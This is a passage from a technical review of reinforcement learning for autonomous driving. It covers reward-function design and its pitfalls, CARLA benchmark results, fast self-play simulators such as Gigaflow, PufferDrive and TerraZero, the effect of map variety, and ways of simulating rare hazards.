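where each *x* is a deviation from ideal driving and each *θ* sets how quickly the score falls as the deviation grows. Each of the three scores is at most 1, so the best possible reward is zero. The first deviation is the change in the car's rate of turn since the last decision, which penalises jerky steering. The second concerns position: on roads at least 4 m wide, the car should keep 2 m from the right-hand kerb, and on narrower ones it should stay in the middle. The third is the difference from the target speed.

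Suppose the car is driving along the 5.5 m wide example street at 7 m/s, slightly too close to the kerb and turning a little:

| | Ideal | Actual | Deviation *x* | *θ* | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in rate of turn | 0 rad/s | 0.1 rad/s | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| Distance from right kerb | 2 m | 1.5 m | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Speed | 8 m/s | 7 m/s | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |

The scores add up to 2.80, so the reward is −0.20. Slowing to 5 m/s for a bend, with perfect steering and position, would lose the car 0.39 points per decision. Ten such decisions would lose it less than 4 points, while hitting the kerb loses 20, so the car scores higher by slowing down for a bend it would otherwise fail to take.

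### Standing still or crashing

The balance is much closer for a car that has stopped. Klose and Mester do not discuss this case, but it follows from their formula if the return ends at the crash. A car that stands still in the ideal position gets full marks for steering and position and almost none for speed, so it loses 0.97 points per decision. With their discount factor of 0.95, standing there forever costs

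$$\frac{1 - \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{8}{3}\right)^2\right)}{1 - 0.95} \approx \frac{0.971}{0.05} \approx 19.4$$

An immediate crash carries a penalty of 20, so standing still is slightly better. With a discount factor of 0.96, the penalty for standing still would be 24.3, and crashing would be better. The two penalties are equal at a discount factor of about 0.951. Parking 25 cm from the ideal position also makes crashing better, because it raises the penalty for standing still to just over 20.

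A car that has stopped with its bumper close to a kerb cannot reverse, because the pedal command covers only throttle and brake. Whether waiting there forever or driving into the kerb gives the better return depends on the second decimal place of the discount factor. Klose and Mester write that they had hardly optimised any of their parameters, so they probably did not intend this balance. The agent still learned to drive, because good driving incurs almost no penalty and so gives a better return than either waiting or hitting the kerb.

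The formula penalizes a later crash even less. If the car drives perfectly for ten decisions and then crashes, the discounted penalty is only 12, so the formula rates that drive well above staying parked. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose a basic check that any driving reward should score a car that drives well and crashes halfway lower than one that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine published reward functions they could check this way, seven failed.

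The reward in the original CARLA paper was one of the seven. Knox and colleagues calculate that, without discounting, a car on a 1 km trip earns 1,003 points for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. They take the damage measure to run from 0 to 1, so even a total wreck directly deducts only 0.00002 points. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggested that their agent avoided pedestrians because hitting one brought a large penalty, which is hard to reconcile with such a small deduction. If Knox and colleagues have the scale right, a crash lowered the agent's total mainly by ending the episode, so that it missed all later rewards.

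The two rewards that passed the check were still lenient. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before it would score higher by staying parked. Under the stricter reward, the limit was one collision per kilometre, about 2,000 times the rate they estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

Knox and colleagues themselves discuss an argument for lenient collision penalties. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty can teach it that the safest policy is not to drive. *DriveMind* (2025) reports this for agents that received penalties but no reward for progress, one of which converged to almost zero speed. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), a study of automated parking, describes agents that avoid collisions by freezing in place or manoeuvring outside the parking area. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising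 it to its proper value as the driving improves.

A reward made of several added terms can have the same effect even when some terms are positive. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained agents in CARLA with a popular reward that adds up scores for speed, position and orientation. When they enlarged the batches of experience behind each update from 256 to 1,024 samples, the driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. On many routes the car simply stayed where it was, because it was in the right place and facing the right way. Their replacement pays only for progress along the route:

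$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod p_t - T$$

Here *RC* is the percentage of the route completed in that step, the factors *p* reduce it for offences such as speeding, and *T* is a one-point deduction for a collision or a red-light violation, either of which also ends the episode. With this reward, larger batches raised the score from 21 to 38. A later version reached 64 after 300 million samples, but was still tested in towns where it had trained.

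By this formula, a car that crashes halfway earns about 49 points and a parked car earns none, so Jaeger and colleagues' reward fails the same check. This matters little for training, since a complete trip without offences still scores highest. But the total reward is a poor guide to whether an imperfect policy should drive at all, because driving scores higher than staying parked long before the policy is safe.

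### Did the real map add rare situations?

Klose and Mester chose OpenStreetMap because they expected a real network to contain complex and rare situations that an artificial one might lack. This is reasonable for the shape of the roads. Gelnhausen has narrow streets and awkward junctions that a designer might not think to draw, and the agent did learn to slow down in narrow places. But they did not train an agent on an artificial network for comparison. One could test the claim by training one agent on invented roads and another on Gelnhausen's, then comparing how they drive in a third town.

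The agent also has to encounter an unusual junction often enough to learn from it. With random restarts and random turns, how often this happened depended on the layout of the town. The agent stored only its last 1,000 experiences for training, so if it did not return to a difficult junction for a while, it lost the examples from its last visit.

Most situations that drivers would call rare involve other people, and the simulated streets had none. The agent could earn its reward with little allowance for them. On the 5.5 m example street, a 1.8 m wide car centred 2 m from the right-hand kerb extends 15 cm over the centreline. This is harmless in an empty town but could cause a collision with oncoming traffic.

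The agent also drove on the same streets throughout, so the experiment can't separate general driving skill from adaptation to Gelnhausen. Its input may have limited that adaptation, because it saw only kerb distances within 12 m. It could not recognise a street by its façades, and a bend in another town would produce similar measurements.

A policy that does not use images can still fail in a new city. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that was trained to imitate drives in Boston and received road geometry and nearby vehicles directly. In simulated Singapore, it reached its goal in 42 per cent of cases. After further practice on Singapore's map, without any recordings of local drivers, the rate rose above 90 per cent. Singapore is a severe test for a policy trained in Boston because its traffic keeps to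 the left, but the result suggests that the streets an agent practises on can matter a great deal.

### A second town: the CARLA baseline of 2017

A year before the Gelnhausen experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested an RL agent in a town it had never seen. They trained it with A3C, in which several copies of the agent, ten in this case, drive in parallel and update the same network. Like PPO, A3C uses a critic. The agent had to reach its destination within the time it would take to drive the best route at 10 km/h. It could ignore speed limits and traffic lights.

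The researchers tested it on four tasks, in the training town and a new one, with weather it had trained in and weather it had not. The table gives the percentage of successful trips by the RL agent:

| Task | Training town | New town | Training town, new weather | New town and weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight road | 89 | 74 | 86 | 68 |
| One turn | 34 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Any route, empty streets | 14 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
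| Any route, with traffic | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The lowest scores are based on so few successful trips that the differences between them mean little, but the larger drops are informative. Adding one turn cut the success rate in the training town from 89 to 34 per cent, so the agent had barely learned to turn corners even where it had practised. It did worse in the new town, although the trips there were only about half as long.

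Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that new weather was easier to handle than a new town, and suggested that this was because the agents had trained in four kinds of weather but only one town. The pattern held for two of the systems they tested, an imitation learner and a conventional system of separate modules. The RL agent was an exception, as its success on one-turn trips fell by half in new weather. Like the RL agent, the modular system struggled in the new town, where its success rate in traffic fell from 77 to 24 per cent.

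Collisions did not end a test trip, so an agent could drive badly and still arrive. On average, in traffic in the training town, the RL agent strayed into the oncoming lane every 180 m, hit a fixed object every 420 m and hit another car every 580 m. To check that ten million steps were enough to learn anything, the researchers trained a copy of the agent to navigate a three-dimensional maze. It did well, scoring 65 points out of 100. This shows that the algorithm worked, but driving may have needed more practice than the maze.

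These results look much worse than those from Gelnhausen, but the tasks were so different that the comparison is weak evidence of which algorithm was better. The Gelnhausen agent received exact distances, had a module to narrow its steering and could go wherever the road led, while the CARLA agent had to find the road in small images and follow a route. Generalisation to new environments and transfer to real roads are still open problems according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which covers around 100 papers that use CARLA.

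### Recorded traffic on nine maps

In 2020, CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios included the kind of traffic that the simulated Gelnhausen lacked. Osiński and colleagues replayed about 2,200 motorway lane changes and 64,700 drives through roundabouts on its nine maps, with the agent in place of the original driver. Each lane-change scenario starts five seconds before the original driver crossed into the next lane, and the agent has ten seconds to complete the change. At a roundabout, the agent must take the original driver's exit and stay within 3 m of that driver's path.

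Osiński and colleagues defend the use of replayed cars, which cannot react to the agent, by arguing that every scenario is solvable because the original driver's path is always safe. Cars that always gave way might also teach the agent to force its way in.

They trained PPO agents with different observations and tested them on the fifth of the scenarios that they had kept aside. The table gives the success rate in per cent, averaged over three training runs, with the standard deviation:

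| Observation | Lane changes | Roundabouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bird's-eye view | 79 ± 3 | 86 ± 4 |
| Four cameras | 77 ± 2 | 89 ± 2 |
| Front camera and lidar | 78 ± 1 | 81 ± 11 |
| Bird's-eye view, last four frames | 81 ± 2 | 76 ± 8 |

The four cameras did slightly better than the bird's-eye view at roundabouts, and most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. These results don't support Osiński and colleagues' description of the bird's-eye view as considerably better than the alternatives. The earlier frames may have helped with lane changes because they show how fast other cars are moving. At roundabouts, some agents given these frames drove too fast and failed to slow down. The researchers suspect that these agents had learned to hold whatever speed the frames showed.

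Changing the reward made a clearer difference. The standard version gave one point for success, took one away for failure, and added a tenth of a point for each of ten stages of the manoeuvre. Agents trained with it succeeded in 83 per cent of the lane changes and 91 per cent of the roundabouts set aside for testing. Without the points for intermediate stages, the figures were 74 and 83 per cent. With those points but no penalty for failure, they were 71 and 76 per cent, although this version had looked just as good as the standard one during training.

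Part of the standard reward's lead may be chance. The same combination of reward and bird's-eye view averaged only 79 and 86 per cent over the three runs in the table above. Against those averages, it leads the version without intermediate points by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The failure penalty still appears to matter, making a difference of 8 to 10 points.

An agent could succeed without driving like the person it replaced. The agents generally drove much faster, probably because the reward did not account for comfort or traffic rules. One agent that could see only ahead learned to change lanes immediately and move back if the new lane was occupied. This worked surprisingly often, but it sometimes led to a crash with a car behind. A human driver in that car might have braked or swerved into someone else, but a replayed car can do neither.

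Osiński and colleagues split the scenarios randomly between training and testing, so the agents were tested in new traffic on the same roads. A policy could therefore score well by learning the shapes of the seven roundabouts. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had tested in a new town but with invented traffic, and Klose and Mester had used neither a new town nor real traffic. None of the three experiments tested a policy in a real car.

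## Training on many maps with fast simulators and self-play

The CARLA agent of 2017 trained in one town for about 10 million steps, and the Gelnhausen agent of 2018 trained in another for about 5 million. Researchers have since been able to train driving agents for billions of steps, in one case a trillion, because they stopped rendering images. Some of those agents trained on tens of thousands of maps.

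### Boxes and line segments

According to *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), simulators that render realistic scenes, such as CARLA, run at tens of frames per second. The paper does not name the hardware. At 30 frames per second, ten million steps would take about four days, twenty billion would take 21 years, and a trillion would take more than a thousand years.

An object-level simulator leaves out rendering. It represents each vehicle as a rectangle with a position, heading and speed, and each road as a series of short line segments. At each step, the program moves the rectangles by a formula and checks whether any overlap. In PufferDrive, a simulator written in C, an agent observes up to 31 other road users within 50 m and up to 128 nearby road segments, each described by seven numbers. With the agent's own state, that makes 1,124 numbers, all of which the simulator already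 stores or can calculate with simple geometry.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built the Gigaflow simulator at Apple for *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Gigaflow covers each lane with four-sided pieces one metre long. A car counts as off the road if its centre or any of its corners lies outside all of these pieces, with an extra check for bends and traffic islands. To save time, the simulator divides the map into a grid and tests each car only against nearby pieces. Because roads don't change during training, it also calculates in advance which parts of the road an agent would observe from each place.

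Graphics processors (GPUs) work fastest when they apply the same calculation to many numbers at once. Gigaflow therefore runs 38,400 separate worlds in parallel on eight GPUs, with up to 150 agents in each. A single neural network computes all the agents' actions in large batches.

### Steps per second

The table gives speeds in agent-steps per second. Wu and colleagues measured the first three simulators on their own machines and took the Gigaflow figure from its developers.

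| Simulator | One consumer GPU | One server GPU | Eight server GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUDrive | 11,000 | 22,000 | – |
| PufferDrive | 320,000 | 745,000 | – |
| TerraZero | 560,000 | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Gigaflow | – | – | 530,000 |

An agent-step is one agent moving once, so one step of a scene with 50 agents counts as 50 agent-steps, whereas a CARLA frame usually simulates one car. Even after accounting for this difference, all the simulators except GPUDrive are at least hundreds of times faster than CARLA.

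The comparison between the fast simulators is less certain. GPUDrive runs on the GPU through a game engine called Madrona. Its developers report about a million steps per second, but Wu and colleagues reached at most 22,000 with settings they consider realistic. PufferDrive's speed seems to depend less on who measures it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports 390,000 steps per second on an RTX 5090, a consumer card.

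The steps also differ in length, lasting 0.1 seconds in TerraZero and 0.3 seconds in Gigaflow. On eight GPUs, TerraZero therefore simulates 280,000 seconds of driving per second and Gigaflow 159,000. Gigaflow's developers also report a higher rate, 1.2 million steps (360,000 seconds of driving) per second, for training that discards uninformative samples before the network learns from them. TerraZero skips such samples too, so the higher rate may be the fairer comparison, and it would make Gigaflow the faster of the two. OpenGigaflow is faster still by its developers' figures, although the set-ups may not match.

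Wu and colleagues argue that TerraZero is also more complete than its rivals because it simulates pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. They describe PufferDrive as limited to one type of agent, but the policy in PufferDrive 2.0, the version Cornelisse and colleagues used, controls cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

### Self-play step by step

The car in Gelnhausen was alone, and the cars around Osiński and colleagues' agent followed recordings. In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other cars. One round of training in Gigaflow goes as follows:

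1. The simulator places between 1 and 150 agents at random on a map and gives each a destination, with up to three waypoints on the way.
2. It draws a body size, a responsiveness to the controls and a set of reward weights for each agent.
3. Each agent observes the road, the nearest other agents and its own weights. It does not observe where the others are going or what their weights are.
4. The network computes an action for every agent, and the simulator moves them all forward by 0.3 seconds.
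5. Each agent receives its own reward. After 128 steps, PPO updates the network from the experience of all agents, and they all drive on with the new version.

The drivers share a network but behave differently because their reward weights differ. The collision penalty, for example, is a random weight between 0 and 3 plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second. At 36 km/h, the penalty is between 1 and 4 points, compared with a reward of 1 point for reaching the destination.

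Suppose a car close to its destination can pull out now or wait ten seconds for a larger gap. Gigaflow uses a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so waiting lowers the value of arriving by about 3 per cent. Counting only the arrival and the collision penalty, the most careless agent gains by pulling out if the risk of a crash is below about 3 per cent, and the most careful agent gains if it is below about 0.8 per cent.

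Other weights set each agent's penalty for running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road, so some agents ignore signals and a few drive against the traffic. An agent cannot tell in advance which kind of driver is approaching, so it has to prepare for several. After training, a user can set the weights by hand to make the same network drive cautiously or aggressively.

Traffic becomes harder as the policy improves, because the other cars improve with it. At first all the cars drive almost at random, and an agent can learn little beyond staying on the road. Once most cars stay on the road, they reach junctions and block each other there, so agents practise merging and giving way. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested this on a motorway where an obstruction forced several lanes into one. After 100 million steps, the agents left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove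 forward and avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. Merging from the far left was still unreliable at 10 billion steps, but at 100 billion every car got through.

Self-play in driving differs partly from self-play in games such as chess, where a better opponent is harder to beat. A better driver also avoids other people's mistakes, so an agent surrounded by good drivers could learn to rely on them. To counter this, Gigaflow makes up to 5 per cent of agents temporarily blind to other vehicles and makes up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. The network learns only from how the other agents cope with them, not from these agents' own driving.

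### Gigaflow's training and test results

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made Gigaflow's maps from eight synthetic CARLA maps with 136 km of lanes, not from real streets. They stretched, sheared and mirrored the eight maps into 128 variants. Mirroring a map turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, which was useful because one of the tests included Singapore, where people drive on the left.

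The full training run covered a trillion steps and 1.6 billion km. It took just under ten days on eight A100 GPUs and cost under $8,000, based on the stated price of less than $5 per million km. The policy and the critic each have about 3 million parameters.

The agents could learn little from most of those kilometres. On a straight road, the critic predicts the return almost perfectly, so PPO has nothing to correct. The program therefore discards the samples in which the action turned out almost exactly as good as predicted, which are about 80 per cent of the total. This filtering more than doubled the training speed. It also produced better drivers in shorter comparison runs, where agents trained without it failed to reach up to 5 per cent of their destinations in time.

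Two other details show how closely the simulator's design and the learned driving depend on each other. Red lights last at most ten seconds during training because, with discounted rewards, a long wait gives agents a higher return for running the light than for stopping. Once the agents rarely left the road, most of the remaining off-road cases came from gaps between neighbouring lanes, some under a millimetre wide, caused by numerical errors in the map files, so the researchers had to count anything within 15 cm of the road as road.

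They then tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training. The CARLA routes are 1 to 3 km long and include staged surprises. The tests in nuPlan and Waymax start from recorded street scenes, last 8 to 14 seconds and cover less than 100 m. Most of the other cars in these two follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and its distance to the car ahead. All scores are out of 100:

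| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, Val14 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The CARLA scores are weak evidence about new roads, since the agent had trained on distorted versions of CARLA's own maps. The nuPlan and Waymax results are more informative because those tests use real street layouts from several cities. They also take the positions of other road users from real sensor recordings, which have missing traffic lights and pedestrians who appear at the last moment. The researchers devised the overall Waymax score themselves, but the separate figures are consistent with it. The policy collided in 0.43 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.59 per cent for the best earlier learned driver.

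Few of these collisions appear to have been the policy's fault. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 collisions in the 44,097 Waymax scenes and judged five avoidable. In most of the others, a rule-based car drove into the agent or the scene began with two objects overlapping. They judged none of the 15 collisions in nuPlan avoidable. The developers made these judgements themselves, although they published videos of every case.

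In the best-known result, the policy drove an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. That is more than three times the distance between police-reported crashes for human drivers in the United States, even though the simulator counted any collision or departure from the road as an incident. But the traffic was much easier. The researchers set all 50 cars in each world to drive cautiously and removed the random disturbances. They also let the cars make decisions 15 times a second instead of about three, and made each car appear 10 cm larger on every side. The figure therefore measures how well cautious copies of one policy avoid incidents among themselves, and is little evidence of how far the policy could drive among people.

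### How much road variety matters

Gigaflow's agents trained only on eight maps and variants of them, so their results do not show how many maps an agent needs. Cornelisse and colleagues varied the number of maps. Each of their maps is a nine-second scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded street traffic. PufferDrive takes the roads and each road user's starting point from the scene, and sets each road user's final position as its goal. The policy then controls every road user. A car at 36 km/h covers 90 m in nine seconds, so ten of these maps contain about a kilometre of driving, far less than a small town offers.

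The reward was much simpler than Gigaflow's, with one point for reaching the goal and minus one for colliding or leaving the road. Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer GPU.

Some of the policies also received a little human driving. A separate network first learned to imitate 30 minutes or 3 hours of it. During self-play, a penalty then kept the policy close to this imitator:

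$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o))\big]$$

Here *L* is the quantity that training minimises, *τ* is the imitator, *π* the policy, *o* an observation and *λ* a constant, set to 0.075. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* is zero when both networks give every action the same probability, and it grows as they disagree. If the imitator would wait at a junction with probability 0.9 and the policy with probability 0.8, the divergence is 0.04. If the policy would wait with probability only 0.1, it is 1.76. Small deviations from the imitator therefore add little to *L*, but driving in a way that people rarely do adds much more. *SPACeR* uses a similar idea with a much larger imitator, trained on all 500,000 scenes in the dataset's training set.

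Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, chosen from 10,000 that the policies had not seen, and ran each scene ten times. They counted a collision as the policy's fault if its car drove into something in front of it. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of at-fault collisions when the policy drove among rule-based cars, and the second is the percentage when it drove among replayed human drivers.

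| Maps | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 42.8 / 46.2 | 33.1 / 34.6 | 37.3 / 39.6 |
| 100 | 28.9 / 29.9 | 16.8 / 18.0 | 21.8 / 24.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 / 7.6 | 4.4 / 5.9 | 5.3 / 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 / 4.1 | 3.5 / 2.4 | 3.0 / 3.5 |
| 50,000 | 3.8 / 4.9 | 2.8 / 2.6 | 3.6 / 2.8 |

For agents trained without human data, increasing the number of training maps from 10 to 1,000 removed most of the collisions with rule-based cars. Increasing it to 10,000 helped a little more, and after that the collision rate levelled off. The rise from 3.2 to 3.8 per cent at 50,000 maps is probably noise. The reported standard errors are about 0.4 percentage points, which is likely too small because the calculation assumes that ten runs of the same scene are independent and leaves out differences between training runs.

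In rule-based traffic, half an hour of human driving cut the collision rate by about 10 percentage points with 10 maps and 12 points with 100, but by only 1.4 points with 1,000, and it made no clear difference with 10,000. Among replayed human drivers, it still helped with 10,000 maps, cutting the rate from 4.1 to 2.4 per cent, and with 50,000, cutting it from 4.9 to 2.6 per cent.

At the small scales, some of the benefit may come from the imitator having seen more roads rather than from human habits. Thirty minutes of driving covers 200 scenes, so a policy trained on only 10 maps was following an imitator that had learned from many more. If this were the whole explanation, three hours of driving, which covers 1,200 scenes, should have helped more. Policies with three hours always did better than those with none, but they did worse than those with 30 minutes in nine of the ten comparisons.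 Many of these differences are small, and the researchers write that they do not fully understand how the imitator's properties affect the result.

Most driving is easier than these 200 scenes. Across all 10,000 test scenes, the policies trained on the most maps caused collisions with replayed drivers in 2.1 per cent of scenes when trained without human data, 0.7 per cent when trained with 30 minutes of human driving and 0.6 per cent with three hours. An imitation system trained on 52 days of driving caused such collisions in 1.6 per cent.

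Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents without self-play, each alone among replayed human drivers. These agents did even better in that kind of traffic, with at-fault collision rates of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but the rates rose to 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when they drove among copies of themselves. The researchers see this as a sign that training with changing partners makes a policy more robust. It could also mean that an agent does best in the kind of traffic it trained in, which would be a problem for any policy trained only with copies of itself.

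### TerraZero

TerraZero, by Wu and colleagues at Applied Intuition, keeps the real road layout from recorded data but discards the recorded drives. It places agents at random on the lanes, sometimes more densely than in any recording, and sets each agent's goal by following the lanes forward from its position. It hides the goal from 30 per cent of the vehicles so that the policy learns to follow the road without one.

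The program then adds traffic and obstacles that the policy does not control, such as rule-based cars with varying driving styles, parked lorries, crashed vehicles, roadworks with cones, and pedestrians who cross the road away from crossings. Each traffic light runs on its own random timing. Agents also differ in size, reward weights and response to the controls, as in Gigaflow, so a single map can produce a practically unlimited number of scenes. The training uses no human driving data.

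On nuPlan's Val14 test, the resulting policy scored 94.2 and Gigaflow scored 93.8. That lead is too small to show that TerraZero's method is better. Gigaflow's score is arguably more impressive, because TerraZero's policy had trained on nuPlan maps of the same four cities and Gigaflow had not.

The difference from earlier systems is larger on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds accidents, roadworks and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes. TerraZero scored 70.9 on InterPlan's 80 official scenes, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner, which was rule-based. Wu and colleagues note that the test situations resemble those the policy had practised. The result therefore supports practising known hazards, but it does not show that the policy can handle hazards that were absent from its training. The researchers also set the policy's reward weights and vehicle response separately for each benchmark,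 without retraining it.

In a third experiment, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of road variety directly by training five policies on different sets of maps: Waymo scenes, all four nuPlan cities, only the American ones, only Las Vegas, and five synthetic CARLA towns. They scored each policy on Waymo scenes and on each of the four nuPlan cities. The choice of training maps made little difference. Average safety scores ranged from 0.722 to 0.740, and scores for resemblance to human driving from 0.720 to 0.731. The CARLA policy narrowly came last on both. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, the policy trained only on American cities did as well as the one trained on all four nuPlan cities, including Singapore.

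This seems to contradict the map-count experiment, in which variety mattered a great deal. Both results make sense if an agent needs varied situations more than it needs many maps. Cornelisse and colleagues' agents always started from the recorded positions, so ten maps gave them ten short scenes to repeat. A whole town with random starts, random goals and random drivers offers far more situations. That would also explain why eight maps were enough for Gigaflow, and it is encouraging for anyone who trains in a copy of one real town, as Sisask and colleagues did in Tartu.

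The evidence for this explanation is still limited. Each score in the transfer experiment is based on only about 100 scenes, and the other cars in the safety test followed recordings. The measure of resemblance may also be too coarse to distinguish the policies. In an earlier version of the measure, cars that never moved scored 0.50, TerraZero scored 0.63 and the human recordings scored only 0.72. A clearer test would repeat the map-count experiment with TerraZero's randomisation switched on.

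### The price of speed

These policies all train on privileged state, so none has learned to interpret a camera image. Researchers have begun to combine self-play with camera images, but this runs much more slowly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that sensing needs much closer modelling before their findings can be applied to a working vehicle.

The physics is also simple. Gigaflow moves each car as if it had one front and one rear wheel that never slip, and caps sideways acceleration at 4 m/s². In Cornelisse and colleagues' version of PufferDrive, an action sets how far the car moves and turns in each step of a tenth of a second. This version limits acceleration and sideways sliding, but lets a car turn by up to 30 degrees per step at any speed. At 36 km/h, such a turn requires a sideways acceleration of 52 m/s², about five times what tyres with a friction coefficient of 1 can provide.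 TerraZero calculates tyre forces for lorries but not for cars. It varies the cars' response to the controls by up to 50 per cent in either direction, but Wu and colleagues concede that this does not fully make up for the missing tyre and suspension behaviour.

Sensor error gets the least attention. Gigaflow adds some noise to the agent's state and randomly hides about half of the observed map points, but it does not compute which cars a lorry would block from view. TerraZero can add noise to observations but does not by default, and PufferDrive's agents receive clean data. All three also assume that the map is correct. TerraZero needs an HD map with lane connections and junction shapes, so a map converted from OpenStreetMap would first need the usual repairs.

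## Rare situations: what simulation can and cannot supply

Gigaflow's agents drove 1.6 billion km in training without passing any roadworks, because the simulated streets contained none, as Wu and colleagues point out. A policy can practise only what the simulator can produce, so whether it learns to handle a rare situation depends on whether someone has modelled all its elements and on how often it then occurs in simulation.

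### What has to be modelled

| Kind of situation | What produces it | Examples | Does the map alone supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual road layout | road geometry | a street too narrow for two cars to pass; a junction of five roads | yes, if the data are right |
| Dangerous interaction | behaviour of other road users | a driver who runs a red light; a car that cuts in and brakes | no, only the place |
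| Unusual appearance or weather | rendering | low sun on a wet road; a lorry lying on its side | no |
| Something nobody thought to model | nothing yet | a load that slides off the lorry ahead; a police officer who waves cars through a red light | no |

Even an unusual layout can get lost in conversion, for example if a default lane width turns the narrow street into an ordinary one.

Real events often combine several kinds of rare situation. Simulating a pedestrian who crosses a dark street in the rain requires a model of walking and images of what a wet camera lens shows at night. Object-level simulators can model the walking but produce no images, so those have to come from rendering or generated video. Liu and Feng (2024) write in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that ordinary examples in image data often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, whereas existing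 methods of rebalancing data can usually handle less than a thousand to one.

The last row of the table changes over time, because a programmer can add a situation once someone has thought of it. Wu and colleagues did this with roadworks. But their scripts cover only some versions of each hazard. Crashed cars stand in one of four arrangements, debris doesn't move, and jaywalkers walk straight to the far side, so none of them turn back halfway. No cyclists are scripted. They are either recorded or controlled by the policy itself, and the Waymo recordings contain very few of them.

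### Why chance exposure is too little

Suppose an event happens on average once per million km. The probability of meeting it at least once in a run of 100,000 km is

$$1 - e^{-100{,}000/1{,}000{,}000} = 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\ \text{per cent}$$

If a situation occurs at random about once every million km, a run has to be 3 million km long to have a 95 per cent chance of including it. One encounter is also not much use, because an unprepared policy will probably crash and learn little about what would have worked.

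A fast simulator can produce many examples of an event this rare, but they would make up a tiny share of the training. Such an event would occur about 1,600 times over Gigaflow's whole training distance. If each occurrence lasted ten steps, only 16,000 of the trillion training steps would contain it, or about one in 60 million.

Liu and Feng explain why such a small share is a problem in itself. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm changes the network by an average over all the steps, called the gradient. Ordinary steps say little about safety, but each one still adds random noise to the average. If *ρ* is the share of safety-critical steps, then under simplifying assumptions

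$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all steps}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{critical steps only})$$

If one step in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger than it would be if the algorithm ignored the ordinary steps. The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because a safer policy has fewer critical steps to learn from.

The calculation assumes that ordinary steps contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Liu and Feng make this assumption mainly to simplify the mathematics, and it is clearly wrong for a policy that still has to learn to keep its lane. A developer who discarded all the ordinary steps could end up with a policy that handles little besides emergencies.

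Wu and colleagues' program trains more often on stretches of driving whose outcomes differed more from the critic's prediction. To compensate, it gives the stretches it draws most often less weight. With full correction, a stretch drawn four times as often as average counts only a quarter as much each time. This makes better use of rare events that have already happened, but it does not produce new ones. To produce them, developers use scripts, variations on recorded crashes, adversarial traffic or weighted sampling.

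### Scripted scenarios

The simplest way to make a rare event frequent is to stage it, so that it happens on every run instead of once in a million kilometres. In the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark, a policy drives set routes through simulated towns, and scripts start hazards along the way. For example, a pedestrian can walk out from behind a parked van when the car comes within a certain distance of it.

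Osiński and colleagues noted in 2020 that the Leaderboard was meant for testing, not training, and that its scenarios did not come from real data. Gigaflow's policy later did well on the official routes without training on these scripted scenarios, which suggests that self-play had already covered much of their content.

Wu and colleagues included scripted hazards in training, which probably helps explain their policy's clear lead on InterPlan. The policy also scored 99.0 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions in ordinary nuPlan traffic. Gigaflow's policy, which trained without scripted roadworks, scored 98.4. These scores give no sign that training on hazards made ordinary driving worse, although the two systems differ in so many other ways that the comparison could miss a small negative effect.

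A script is limited by the timing its author chooses. If a pedestrian steps out half a second later, or runs instead of walking, the car may need to respond differently, and a policy that passes one version can fail the other.

### Variations on recorded crashes

Crash records describe real events, and a program can vary their details. Early experiments were small. Osiński and colleagues mention one in which Waymo replayed 72 accident scenarios in a simulator and found that its system would have reacted better than the human drivers. A policy trained on 72 fixed recordings could memorise them.

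In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) reconstructed crashes from a Chinese accident database, derived typical situations from them, and used simulated annealing to search for more dangerous variations. The search program starts with one set of values, such as the speeds and distances of the cars, changes some of them and runs the scenario again. It keeps a change that makes the outcome more dangerous. Early in the search, it sometimes also keeps one that doesn't, so that it does not get stuck near the first crash it finds.

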